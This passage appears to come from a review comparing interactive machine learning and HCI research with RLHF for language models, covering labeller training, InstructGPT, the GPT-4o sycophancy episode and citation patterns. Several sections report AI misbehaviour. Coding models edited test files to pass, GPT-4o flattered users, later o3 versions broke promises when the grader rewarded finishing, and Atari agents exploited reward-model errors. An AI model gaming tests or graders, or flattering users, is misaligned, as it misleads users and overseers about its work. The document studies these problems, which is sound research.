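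The type of explanation affected what people said. Lists of keywords prompted 69% of the comments about weights, and explanations that pointed to a similar email prompted 63% of the suggestions to combine features. A system that shows people only words will mainly get feedback about words. This makes it hard to find out what users "naturally" want to tell a learning system, because they have to respond to something, and its design has already limited what they are likely to say. People could also like an explanation for reasons that had little to do with its content. Some participants were charmed by the similarity-based explanations, which began with "Wow!", although only 4 of the 13 could use them to predict where a new email would go.

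### Corrections with unexpected effects

A reason can give a learner information that a label doesn't. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose colleague Bob writes to her about both hockey and work. If she moves his message about hockey to her sports folder, the system can't determine whether she moved it because of the topic or because Bob sent it, so it might put his next project report there too. She could keep correcting it until it has enough examples to distinguish the two explanations, but the hockey season might end before then. If she could specify "hockey" as the reason, one correction might be enough.

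People given this control can also make the system worse. In 2008, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues let people give feedback on keywords while a classifier was still early in training and had little data. The feedback improved accuracy, but the classifier's behaviour often swung widely during this early period. Some users' corrections left its predictions worse.

In 2011, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues presented a system in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naïve Bayes Text Classification* that let people ask questions such as why a message would go to a particular folder. It responded with a chart of how strongly each word counted towards the folder. If people disagreed, they could drag the bars, and the system immediately adjusted its predictions. Amershi and colleagues report that most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate this way. But every participant ran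 into difficulties. They struggled to choose among thousands of words, and when they changed one, they couldn't see why seemingly unrelated emails moved to different folders.

The arithmetic of the classifier, known as naive Bayes, shows how this can happen. It multiplies the evidence from all the words in an email. Suppose it has two equally full folders, Résumés and News, and the word "job" counts 2 to 1 in favour of Résumés. The other words in a certain news report count 3 to 1 in favour of News. Together they give

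$$\frac{2}{1} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

so the odds favour News and the report goes to the right folder. Now a user notices that the system has misfiled somebody's job application and raises the weight of "job" to 8 to 1. The application moves to Résumés as intended. But the odds for the news report are now 8 to 3, so it moves there too. The user has given a perfectly good reason for one email and unintentionally made a rule for all of them. Labelling the application would have had a much smaller effect.

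In his later work, Kulesza mostly tried to help users understand the controls they had rather than give them simpler ones. Amershi and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Kulesza and others gave users of a music recommender a 15-minute tutorial on how it worked. The more people learned about the recommender while using it, the more satisfied they were with its choices, though satisfaction could also have made them more interested in learning about it.

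The 2015 paper replaced the human tutor with explanations from the system itself. Its prototype, EluciDebug, sorts messages into folders and shows which words led to each prediction and how folder sizes affected it. Users make corrections in the same display. Kulesza and colleagues call this explanatory debugging and set out principles for it. The explanation should describe the real model and leave out nothing important, without overwhelming the user. The system should always honour corrections, let people reverse them, and show even small changes in its reasoning after each one. Showing these changes would have helped people who couldn't see why a news report had moved, and CueFlik's users had already shown the value of being able to undo changes.

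EluciDebug's users understood their system 52% better than people using a traditional learning system and, in the most favourable comparison, corrected its mistakes twice as efficiently. But its word-counting classifier is unusually easy to explain because it has one number for each word and folder. A reward model based on a large neural network has no comparable list that a labeller could inspect and adjust, so the principle of explaining the real model is much harder to follow. Whatever the type of model, a correction is more useful when it includes the reason.

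Asking for reasons can improve the labels too. Crowd workers judging the relevance of search results gave better judgements when they had to include a reason, even when the researchers ignored the reasons. Experienced workers took 29 seconds per item with a reason, compared with 27 without.

### What a comparison leaves out

The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 study had a role close to the oracle's, since they could compare two clips but not say why they preferred one. Like Simon, the system chose questions on which its models disagreed. Simon's committee included every rule that could be correct, so each answer was sure to eliminate half of them, but the 2017 system's three neural networks offered no such guarantee. Random questions sometimes worked better even with synthetic labels, which ruled out human confusion as the cause. People may also find it hard to judge the pairs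 that divide the models.

The findings about control may not fully apply to the contractors who made these comparisons. They were following somebody else's description of the task, so they had no lesson plan of their own for a stream of questions to disrupt. The findings about reasons are harder to dismiss. Suppose a labeller compares two answers about the dose of a medicine, one brusque and accurate, the other friendly and wrong. The labeller chooses the first because of the dose, but the reward model could just as well learn that people like brusqueness. More comparisons will separate tone from accuracy if the two vary independently. If the system's accurate answers also tend to be brusque, the confusion can last, as in the case of Alice's system with Bob and hockey.

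Later researchers found several ways to collect more than a choice. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had people mark the irrelevant or false parts of an answer and note missing information. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault and rewarded the language model segment by segment as it wrote. In the medicine example, the labeller could mark the wrong dose and leave the friendly sentence alone. Developers can also change how much each fault matters without collecting new labels. But they have to choose the list of faults beforehand, so labellers can't record an objection that isn't on it.

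Written criticism has no such list. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) asked people to write down what was wrong with a model's summaries. A language model then produced several revisions of each summary, and the researchers selected the one that best reflected the criticism and trained on the selected revisions. With only 100 pieces of written feedback, they brought a version of GPT-3 to roughly human level at summarising. So little feedback was enough partly because the model could already process written language. In 2007, a programmer had to turn a comment like "last names would be better indicators" into a feature, whereas a language model can act on it directly. This removes the obstacle that had kept Stumpf and colleagues from using half of what their participants said.

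*ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Wedin and colleagues, 2023) turns a user's comments on a chatbot's replies into general principles. The user can praise, criticise or rewrite a reply, and the tool proposes a principle to add to the chatbot's instructions. Fourteen people compared it with a version in which they wrote the principles unaided. They found it easier to turn their feedback into principles with the tool, and felt that the results guided the chatbot better. This is close to explanatory debugging, since users can read the rules their corrections produce. It also has the same weakness as the chart of words. A principle written in response to one bad reply, such as "keep answers short", applies to every later reply, including those where the user wants more detail.

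### Better ways to compare

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) kept comparisons as the form of feedback but built an interface that lets people compare groups of robot behaviours. One part of the screen clusters all the sampled behaviours by similarity. The other shows two groups side by side, and the person can choose these groups or accept the system's suggestions. In six simulated robotics tasks, this approach increased the final rewards by 69%.

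Much of the appeal of comparing groups is that one judgement can supply many preferences. If somebody prefers every behaviour in a group of five to every behaviour in another group of five, that judgement supplies 25 pairwise preferences. Five of them will be wrong if one behaviour in the preferred group is actually worse than all five in the other. The gain therefore depends on whether each cluster contains behaviours that people would judge alike. The overview should help with this, because a person can notice the odd one out before answering. It also lets people browse the behaviours and choose which to compare, as Simon's teachers could, whereas the 2017 contractors had to judge the pairs they were given.

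Long texts are harder to show in a gallery than robot behaviours. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for comparing them. It breaks two answers into individual claims, highlights those most relevant to the conversation and links similar claims in the two answers. A labeller can then look for differences without holding several paragraphs in memory. In a study with 160 crowd workers, the interface improved the accuracy of their feedback by an average of 5% and added 18 seconds to the average time. It helped most when people were unsure.

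Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long a comparison took before. Suppose labellers were right 70% of the time and are now right 75%. Random guessing would give 50%, so their margin over guessing has grown from 20 points to 25. The number of labels needed to average out the errors is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that margin, and (25/20)² is about 1.56, so each label is worth about 56% more.

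| Time per comparison before | Time with 18 seconds added | Increase in time | Increase in value per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 38 seconds | 90% | 56% |
| 60 seconds | 78 seconds | 30% | 56% |
| 120 seconds | 138 seconds | 15% | 56% |

On these assumptions, it would be better to collect more ordinary labels for short texts and use the new interface for long ones. However, more labels only average out random errors. If people consistently overlook a false claim in a fluent paragraph, asking more of them may not help, and an interface that draws attention to the claim could be worth the time even for a short answer.

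Measuring accuracy also requires an answer key, which makes sense for a question of fact but less so when the labeller is the person the system is supposed to serve. If Alice prefers a blunt answer and the key lists the polite one as better, she hasn't made a mistake.

### Fitting people to the model

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap between people and oracles by trying to make people's answers fit the algorithm's assumptions. An algorithm that learns from comparisons has to assume how people make them, for example by summed reward or by regret. When that assumption is poor, researchers usually look for a better one.

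They tested three ways of doing this. They showed people the quantities that people should compare according to the model, such as the total reward in each clip. They trained people to use a particular model. And they changed the wording of the question, since asking about the outcome of a clip encourages a different kind of judgement from asking about the quality of the decisions in it. All three had significant effects on people's answers.

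The idea of training people to teach in a way that suits the learner had appeared in work with Simon fifteen years earlier. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz compared people's teaching with the best possible strategy. To teach "house", the best teacher first shows a house, and then another that differs in everything that doesn't matter. This reduces the 64 possible rules to 8. Three more examples, each changing one property that matters, reduce these to 4, 2 and finally 1, so five examples are enough. Without being told the strategy, only 2 of 24 people gave the most informative kind of second example. In a second experiment with a simulated Simon, the researchers explained the strategy to one group, and people who used it taught much faster.

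The two papers are connected through Knox and Cakmak, who wrote the 2014 survey with two other researchers. Cakmak and Thomaz changed which examples people showed, but not the correct labels, so a pink triangle on a square was still a house after the instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the answers themselves, so the same person might prefer the first of two clips before the training and the second after it.

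One can defend this as better measurement. "Which do you prefer?" is a vague question when the choice is between the car speeding towards a wall and the one that got scraped avoiding a crash. Someone could reasonably prefer the first for its condition and the second for its driving. If the algorithm takes an answer about driving as an answer about condition, it will learn the wrong goal even though the person made no mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they are trying to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Similarly, when a doctor explains what "severe" means on a pain scale, we wouldn't normally think the explanation changes the patient's pain.

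The objection is that this training makes people adapt to an algorithm that should be designed to suit them. Thomaz and Breazeal faced a similar mismatch when players used rewards to give Sophie advice, and they changed the learner. Training people to ignore whatever the model leaves out also removes evidence that the model is wrong. If labellers keep choosing clips that summed reward can't explain, a researcher may eventually discover that the labellers are thinking about what happens after the clip ends. Once labellers have learned to add up the rewards, their choices will fit the model and the researcher won't see the problem.

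The defence is strongest for changes to the question. Researchers can make these without knowing what people want, and people are told openly what their answers will be used for. The defence is weaker for the other two methods. To show somebody the total reward in a clip, researchers must already know the reward function, which is what RLHF is supposed to discover. They can know it in an experimental game because they have told the players what each event is worth, so they can also check whether better-fitting answers lead to a better estimate of the goal. They have no such check with a chatbot, and training meant to change only how people answer could also teach them what to value.

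Researchers could test this by training one system on answers from people who had been taught the model and another on answers from people who hadn't. Both groups could then use the finished systems, without instructions about how to judge them, and say in their own words what was wrong. If people were more satisfied with the first system, teaching them the model would have helped them say what they meant. If the first system only fitted its own data better, the researchers would have made labelling more consistent but failed the people the labels were supposed to represent.

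## InstructGPT: feedback from hired labellers instead of users

In the 2017 experiments, contractors were given a sentence or two describing what a robot or game player should do. People use language models for far more varied purposes, so developers had to decide whose judgement would represent everyone's. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI applied RLHF to language models and came to rely on small teams of hired labellers whom they trained closely.

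### Labellers who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model. Labellers read a passage and chose the best of four continuations. As in 2017, the researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained against it. Without any restraint, this produced gibberish such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

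$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score for continuation y of passage x, ρ is the original model's probability of writing y, and π is the new model's. If the new model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a continuation, and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.46.

Five thousand choices were enough to teach GPT-2 to continue stories cheerfully. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time. Summaries took 60,000 choices and turned out less well. Labellers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the posts. The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some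 labellers looked for copying because it was a quick way to check accuracy. When choosing the best of four texts, researchers agreed with labellers about 40% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% agreement.

Ziegler and colleagues had also tried collecting human judgements throughout training. As GPT-2 improved, labellers judged its latest summaries, and the researchers retrained the reward model on these judgements 19 times. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model trained only on labels collected beforehand, by 64% to 36% for Reddit posts and 65% to 35% for news. But a bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and by the time anyone noticed a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. For these practical reasons, the researchers recommended collecting labels in large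 batches instead.

Labellers had no way to intervene when training went wrong, whereas users of the earlier CueFlik system had an undo button. In one run, a programming error trained the model to produce fluent text that earned low rewards. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that lets Toyota's factory workers stop the production line.

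An earlier version of the task asked labellers for marks from 1 to 10, which drifted during training because the labellers adjusted to the model's current standard. MacGlashan and colleagues had measured the same effect with virtual dogs two years before. The 2019 paper doesn't cite them, so its finding was a rediscovery.

### Training the labellers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, switched to collecting comparisons in batches and worked much more closely with their labellers. The researchers defined the task as writing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labellers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. In paid training sessions, labellers sometimes learned straight after a comparison which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later they could ask questions in a shared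 chat room or on video calls. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. When researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. They may have noticed things they had overlooked, or some may have just deferred to the others.

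The team used 64,832 comparisons to train a model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, were preferred 43% of the time. Part of the gain came from longer summaries, but most of it remained after the researchers controlled for length. As they trained the model harder to raise its reward model score, people's opinion of the summaries improved and then fell, until summaries with higher scores were worse.

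Stiennon and colleagues also considered "labeler drift", a gradual change in labellers' criteria. In most batches they included comparisons between human-written summaries and an unchanged model's summaries, and the share of labellers preferring each stayed roughly constant. This is a sensible check for what Kulesza and colleagues had called concept evolution, but it measures only the average. The share might not change if some labellers became stricter while others became more lenient.

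### InstructGPT's three stages

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost anything OpenAI's customers typed. They trained GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, in three stages.

In the first stage, labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. In the second, labellers ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned from every pair in each ranking using the Bradley–Terry formula. In the third, reinforcement learning on new prompts trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. A penalty like Ziegler's kept the language model close to its first-stage version.

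| Stage | Training prompts from labellers | Training prompts from customers | What labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 11,295 | 1,430 | Written answers |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rankings |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings supplied between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties. In the last stage, the reward model scored about 256,000 answers without anyone looking at them.

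About 40 contractors did the labelling. The researchers selected them by checking how closely candidates' rankings and flags for sensitive text matched the researchers' own, and by grading the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they also asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, most were under 35, and Filipino and Bangladeshi were the most common nationalities. None disagreed that the task was enjoyable, though about a third found it repetitive.

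The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group, which had not been screened, agreed 77% of the time. Screening may have improved the labels in other ways, but these figures don't suggest that it made them more consistent.

In the main test, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3 itself. The second group of labellers gave similar results. The model's success is more impressive because labellers had put helpfulness first during training, but the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. However, every judgement came from a labeller, so none of these figures measures whether the customers who wrote the prompts were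 satisfied.

### How the loop differs from interactive machine learning

| | Crayons | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives feedback | The designer who needs the classifier | Contractors judging answers to other people's prompts |
| When the model changes | Within about three seconds | After a batch of labels and a training run |
| Whether the person sees the effect | Yes, before the next correction | Mostly not |
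| Whose goals count | The designer's | Those of researchers, labellers and customers together |

InstructGPT's labellers mostly ranked answers from models that had completed only the first stage of training, so their earlier rankings had not influenced the answers they saw. They could learn from the researchers, who answered their questions and revised the instructions, but not from the effects of their own feedback.

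Ouyang and colleagues openly discuss whose goals their model served. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions, the labellers interpreted them, and the customers chose the prompts. Many of the customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Labellers had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted, and the researchers acknowledged that these guesses might be wrong.

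### The case for hired labellers

An interactive system can follow one person's corrections because the result affects only that person. Many people share a chatbot like ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If every correction changed the model immediately, a user who disliked apologies could remove them for everybody, and a malicious user could cause much more harm.

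Updates also take a lot of computing. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, the work that a machine doing a million billion operations a second completes in 60 days. That was under 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3, so a company can easily do it occasionally, but not after every click. Each update also needs testing, because improving a model at one task can make it worse at others. InstructGPT initially got worse at some standard reading and translation tests.

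The third argument is that consistent labels are easier to learn from. The summaries of 2020 were much better than the copied ones of 2019, which seems to support this, but the 2020 project also used larger models and a different training procedure. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others did not improve their reward model. The evidence is better for explaining the task well than for selecting labellers who already agree. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually had each comparison labelled once so it could cover more of them.

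### The case against, and the problem of averaging

Consistent labels can hide disagreements that people have for good reasons. Revolt, the crowdsourcing tool, used disagreement to find categories that needed clearer definitions. Most comparisons in InstructGPT were labelled by only one contractor, so the researchers usually couldn't tell whether others would have disagreed.

Suppose that 60% of labellers prefer brief answers to a certain question and 40% prefer detailed ones. The reward model learns a difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of brevity. With Ziegler's penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the original model's odds of a brief answer by

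$$e^{0.41/\beta} \approx 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

If the original model wrote both kinds equally often and β is 1, the new model writes brief answers 60% of the time, which matches the labellers. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the odds of a brief answer are 1.5⁵⁰ to 1, or about 640 million to 1, so the 40% who prefer the other kind almost never get it. Actual training stops well short of this optimum, and InstructGPT also kept training on ordinary text, but the calculation shows how optimisation can make a model almost always give the answer that only a modest majority prefers.

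The reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can score responses differently when someone writes "explain in detail". InstructGPT followed explicit requests of this kind more reliably than GPT-3. That helps people who can describe what they want, but it helps less when people discover what they want only by seeing a few attempts, as they did when sorting web pages or using Wekinator.

Ouyang and colleagues write that no system can satisfy everyone's preferences at once, and suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups. Personalisation could remove the conflict over brief and detailed answers, because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else's. But giving each group its own model can't settle disputes about answers that harm third parties, such as when one group wants help writing insults and another group receives them. A personal model also needs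 feedback from its user, which brings back the difficulties of interpreting users' feedback.

### Users' ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into those difficulties in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

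The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial separately, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI doesn't explain what the main signal consisted of, so the episode doesn't show that hired labellers would have prevented the flattery.

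In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. TAMER had relied on a trainer who could see that a bad Tetris move would cause trouble later. But a user who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan may not find out for months that the praise was harmful, and by then the rating is already in the training data.

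Before the release, several expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the trial results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to give more weight to such impressions. The testers had talked with the model at length and could describe a vague unease, whereas users who clicked thumbs-up could show approval but not explain it. Stumpf and colleagues had let their 13 students write whatever they liked about a classifier for much the same reason.

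The LessWrong post *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* objects that OpenAI never committed to using these ratings only for assessment and no longer as a reward. That rule would prevent a model from learning directly to seek thumbs-up ratings, but it would not have stopped this release, because users' approval in the trial had also persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. OpenAI keeps the signal because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. It could use thumbs-down ratings to find conversations that need a closer look, without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up.

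### AI graders and checkable rewards

Human judgements are now only part of the feedback. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes training on many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and consistent with the company's written rules. Developers increasingly get these signals from automatic graders. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run tests on code. Where no such check exists, developers can give a language model written principles and ask it to choose the better of two answers. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind in 2022, using a model's comparisons to teach harmlessness while people continued to judge helpfulness.

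An automatic grader can score every attempt at any hour, and unlike a human teacher it doesn't get bored. In these respects it is closer to the oracle of active-learning research, but it can still reward the wrong thing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks and rewarded them only for passing tests. Both learned to edit the test files, which a person watching them work would probably have objected to.

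### Later versions of o3 followed the grader more

A model can also learn to look for whatever its grader rewards. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader.

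They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The opposite preferences were important because in early tests with only one preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so following the grader could have been an attempt to please the developers.

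Both copies then received a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but couldn't finish the work without it. The researchers repeated this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
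|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which models could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four stages of training, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, company leaders and an invented European law. Their behaviour changed much less when two of the others conflicted, so they had not just become more responsive to everyone.

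The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. The released o3 also had safety training, which might have changed the result. The researchers did not train a comparable model on human judgements alone, so the study can't show whether automatic graders encourage this behaviour more than people do. GPT-2 had learned to satisfy labellers who checked for copying, but nothing suggests that it represented the labellers or their habits.

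Ho and colleagues imagined a writer, Allen, who learned from praise, whereas the late version of o3 behaved more like a learner that tries to get praise. If a model is honest because the grader rewards honesty, its developers have little reason to expect honesty when it detects no grader.

### Which findings about human teachers still apply

Hired labellers don't see the model change, so most of the benefits of rapid correction don't apply to them. Findings about how people understand the labelling task still apply, including findings that their criteria drift. Ouyang and colleagues call for more research on how instructions and interfaces affect labels, a kind of question HCI researchers had been studying for years.

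More of the older findings apply again to thumbs-up ratings, because these come from end users. Like Cobot's users, these users choose when to respond and what they mean by it. A developer who adds up the ratings needs to know who gave them and why, and wouldn't learn either by paying more consistent labellers.

Automated grading avoids the fatigue and changes of mind that can affect human graders partway through a batch. But developers still have to write the tests and principles, and Shankar and colleagues found that people often work out their criteria only after seeing a model's mistakes. Developers therefore need to see what the model has learned from their grader, and this has become much harder. Crayons displayed its mistakes on the photograph within seconds, whereas Højmark and colleagues had to train 36 altered copies of o3 for each stage they examined, just for the tests of coding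 style.

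## How much the two literatures cite each other

The cases so far compare individual papers, and a different selection could make the two fields look closer together or further apart. Reference lists offer a rougher but broader test. If alignment researchers regularly drew on research about people and interactive systems, their papers should cite work from the conferences where much of it appears. Five of the main ones are CHI, IUI, UIST (which covers interface technology), HRI and RO-MAN.

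### Five reference lists

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) continued the 2017 work on learning to play games from comparisons. OpenAI applied the method to language models in its 2020 paper on summaries and its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, and Anthropic did the same in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers robots and games as well as language models.

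| Subject of the paper | References counted | From the five conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games, 2018 | 57 | 0 |
| Summaries, 2020 | 73 | 0 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 91 | 0 |
| Helpful and harmless assistant, 2022 | 63 | 0 |
| Survey of RLHF, entries from Abdelkareem to Hermann | 138 | 5, all from HRI |

The survey's count covers only the first part of its alphabetical reference list, so five is a minimum for the whole list. The other four lists are complete, and none of their 284 entries comes from the five conferences. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues cites at least two papers from those conferences, Picbreeder (CHI) and Knox and Stone's study of continuous tasks (IUI).

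Three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper also worked on the Atari paper a year later, so at least some of the Atari paper's researchers had cited HCI work before but didn't cite it there. Bai and colleagues don't cite the 2017 paper, although Tom Brown and Dario Amodei helped write both papers. They cite later papers that built on it, as researchers often do when a method has become familiar.

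The sample is also less varied than it looks. If the 284 entries were independent random draws, finding none from the five conferences would suggest that such references make up less than about 1% of the literature. But Amodei is an author of three of the four papers, and several people worked on both of OpenAI's. The zeros may reflect the citation habits of one group of colleagues more than those of alignment researchers in general.

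Some references are also less likely than others to be about people. Bai and colleagues cite about a dozen works on detecting unusual inputs, but only about half as many on training models from human feedback. Much of their paper is about how performance changes with model size, a subject on which HCI conferences had little relevant work. A better measure would count how many of the references about human feedback came from HCI.

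The conference where a paper appeared is also an imperfect guide to its subject. The survey's 138 entries include two from a journal of human-robot interaction, one from a journal of interactive intelligent systems, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's survey, which appeared at a conference on designing interactive systems. Including these four would raise the count from five to nine. The count also leaves out TAMER, which appeared at a conference on knowledge capture, and COACH, which appeared at a machine-learning conference, although each came from watching people train agents.

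All these figures cover alignment papers citing HCI, and HCI papers could cite alignment work at a quite different rate. Surveys of interactive machine learning from 2018 or 2020 would be a poor test of this, since researchers first fine-tuned language models on human preferences in 2019. HCI papers from 2022 onwards would be a fairer test.

### Citing an algorithm or using a finding about people

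A paper can cite TAMER for its algorithm or for Knox and Stone's findings about trainers, and only the findings would change what a designer expects from the people giving feedback. Telling these uses apart requires looking at what each citation is for, because a count of conferences doesn't show it.

Ibarz and colleagues cite TAMER and Deep TAMER as earlier methods. In their own experiment, agents learned nine Atari games from recordings of an expert's play and from comparisons between short clips. An oracle made most of the comparisons, but contractors made them in some runs. In three games, agents trained on the contractors' comparisons did clearly worse.

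In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could gain by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked the agent down for dying, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, perhaps to encourage it, but this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating useless behaviour.

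These pits closely resemble Knox and Stone's positive circuits, loops in which praise for individual steps becomes worth more than finishing the task. Knox and Stone had described the problem at RO-MAN in 2012 and tested a remedy in the IUI study that the 2017 paper cites. The Atari paper cites neither. It acknowledges that the effect isn't new and credits a machine-learning conference paper by MacGlashan and colleagues with the general argument that "humans are bad at shaping reward", but it doesn't include Knox and Stone's explanation of the loops.

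Even the warning that people are bad at shaping reward was passed on without the fact that MacGlashan and colleagues had built COACH to make use of the way people judge. A designer who remembers only the warning will probably try to stop people from shaping reward, when a learner that interpreted their feedback differently might have learned what they meant.

In another experiment, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them. In three games the agents learned to exploit errors in the frozen models, so the predicted reward rose while the true score fell. When the annotator kept adding labels during training, they could mark down such behaviour as soon as it became common. Fails and Olsen had built much the same cycle of looking and correcting into Crayons, but Ibarz and colleagues compare theirs to adversarial training, in which developers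 train a neural network on inputs designed to make it fail.

### Decisions about labellers

Bai and colleagues' method was closer to interactive machine learning than InstructGPT's was. Crowd workers talked with a model about whatever they liked, chose the better of two replies at each turn, and continued the conversation from there. For about five weeks, the researchers replaced the models roughly once a week with ones trained on the latest choices. A worker could then talk with a model that had learned from their own earlier choices, though after a wait of about a week, compared with three seconds in Crayons.

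The researchers had to make several decisions about people, mostly on their own judgement. They selected workers by the quality of their writing, conjecturing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges of a reply. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, which the researchers call poor compared with similar projects. This gives the conjecture little support, but doesn't refute it, because they didn't compare good writers with bad ones.

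The way the researchers collected examples of harm caused more trouble. They asked workers to provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful reply, so these conversations tended to get worse as they went on. The researchers came to believe that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead. This is an HCI problem, even if an HCI researcher might not have predicted it, because a choice about what people should click on changed what the model could learn.

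The InstructGPT paper calls designing ways for labellers to give feedback "an interesting human-computer interaction problem", but it cites nothing from the five conferences on the subject. Both of OpenAI's papers cite work by Kreutzer and colleagues on whether users' feedback can improve machine translation, and the paper on summaries also cites a study of how to interpret people's clicks on search results. The evidence about users that they cite therefore comes from research on language and information retrieval.

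Kaufmann and colleagues make better use of research about people. They place RLHF at the intersection of artificial intelligence and HCI, and cite a 2017 HRI paper for the finding that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A nervous driver, for example, might want a self-driving car to drive more or less cautiously than they do. This finding helps explain why a system might ask people for judgements instead of copying them. The other four HRI works they cite present two learning methods, a software library and a probabilistic model of human behaviour. They also cite textbooks on psychometrics and survey research for evidence about how people answer questions.

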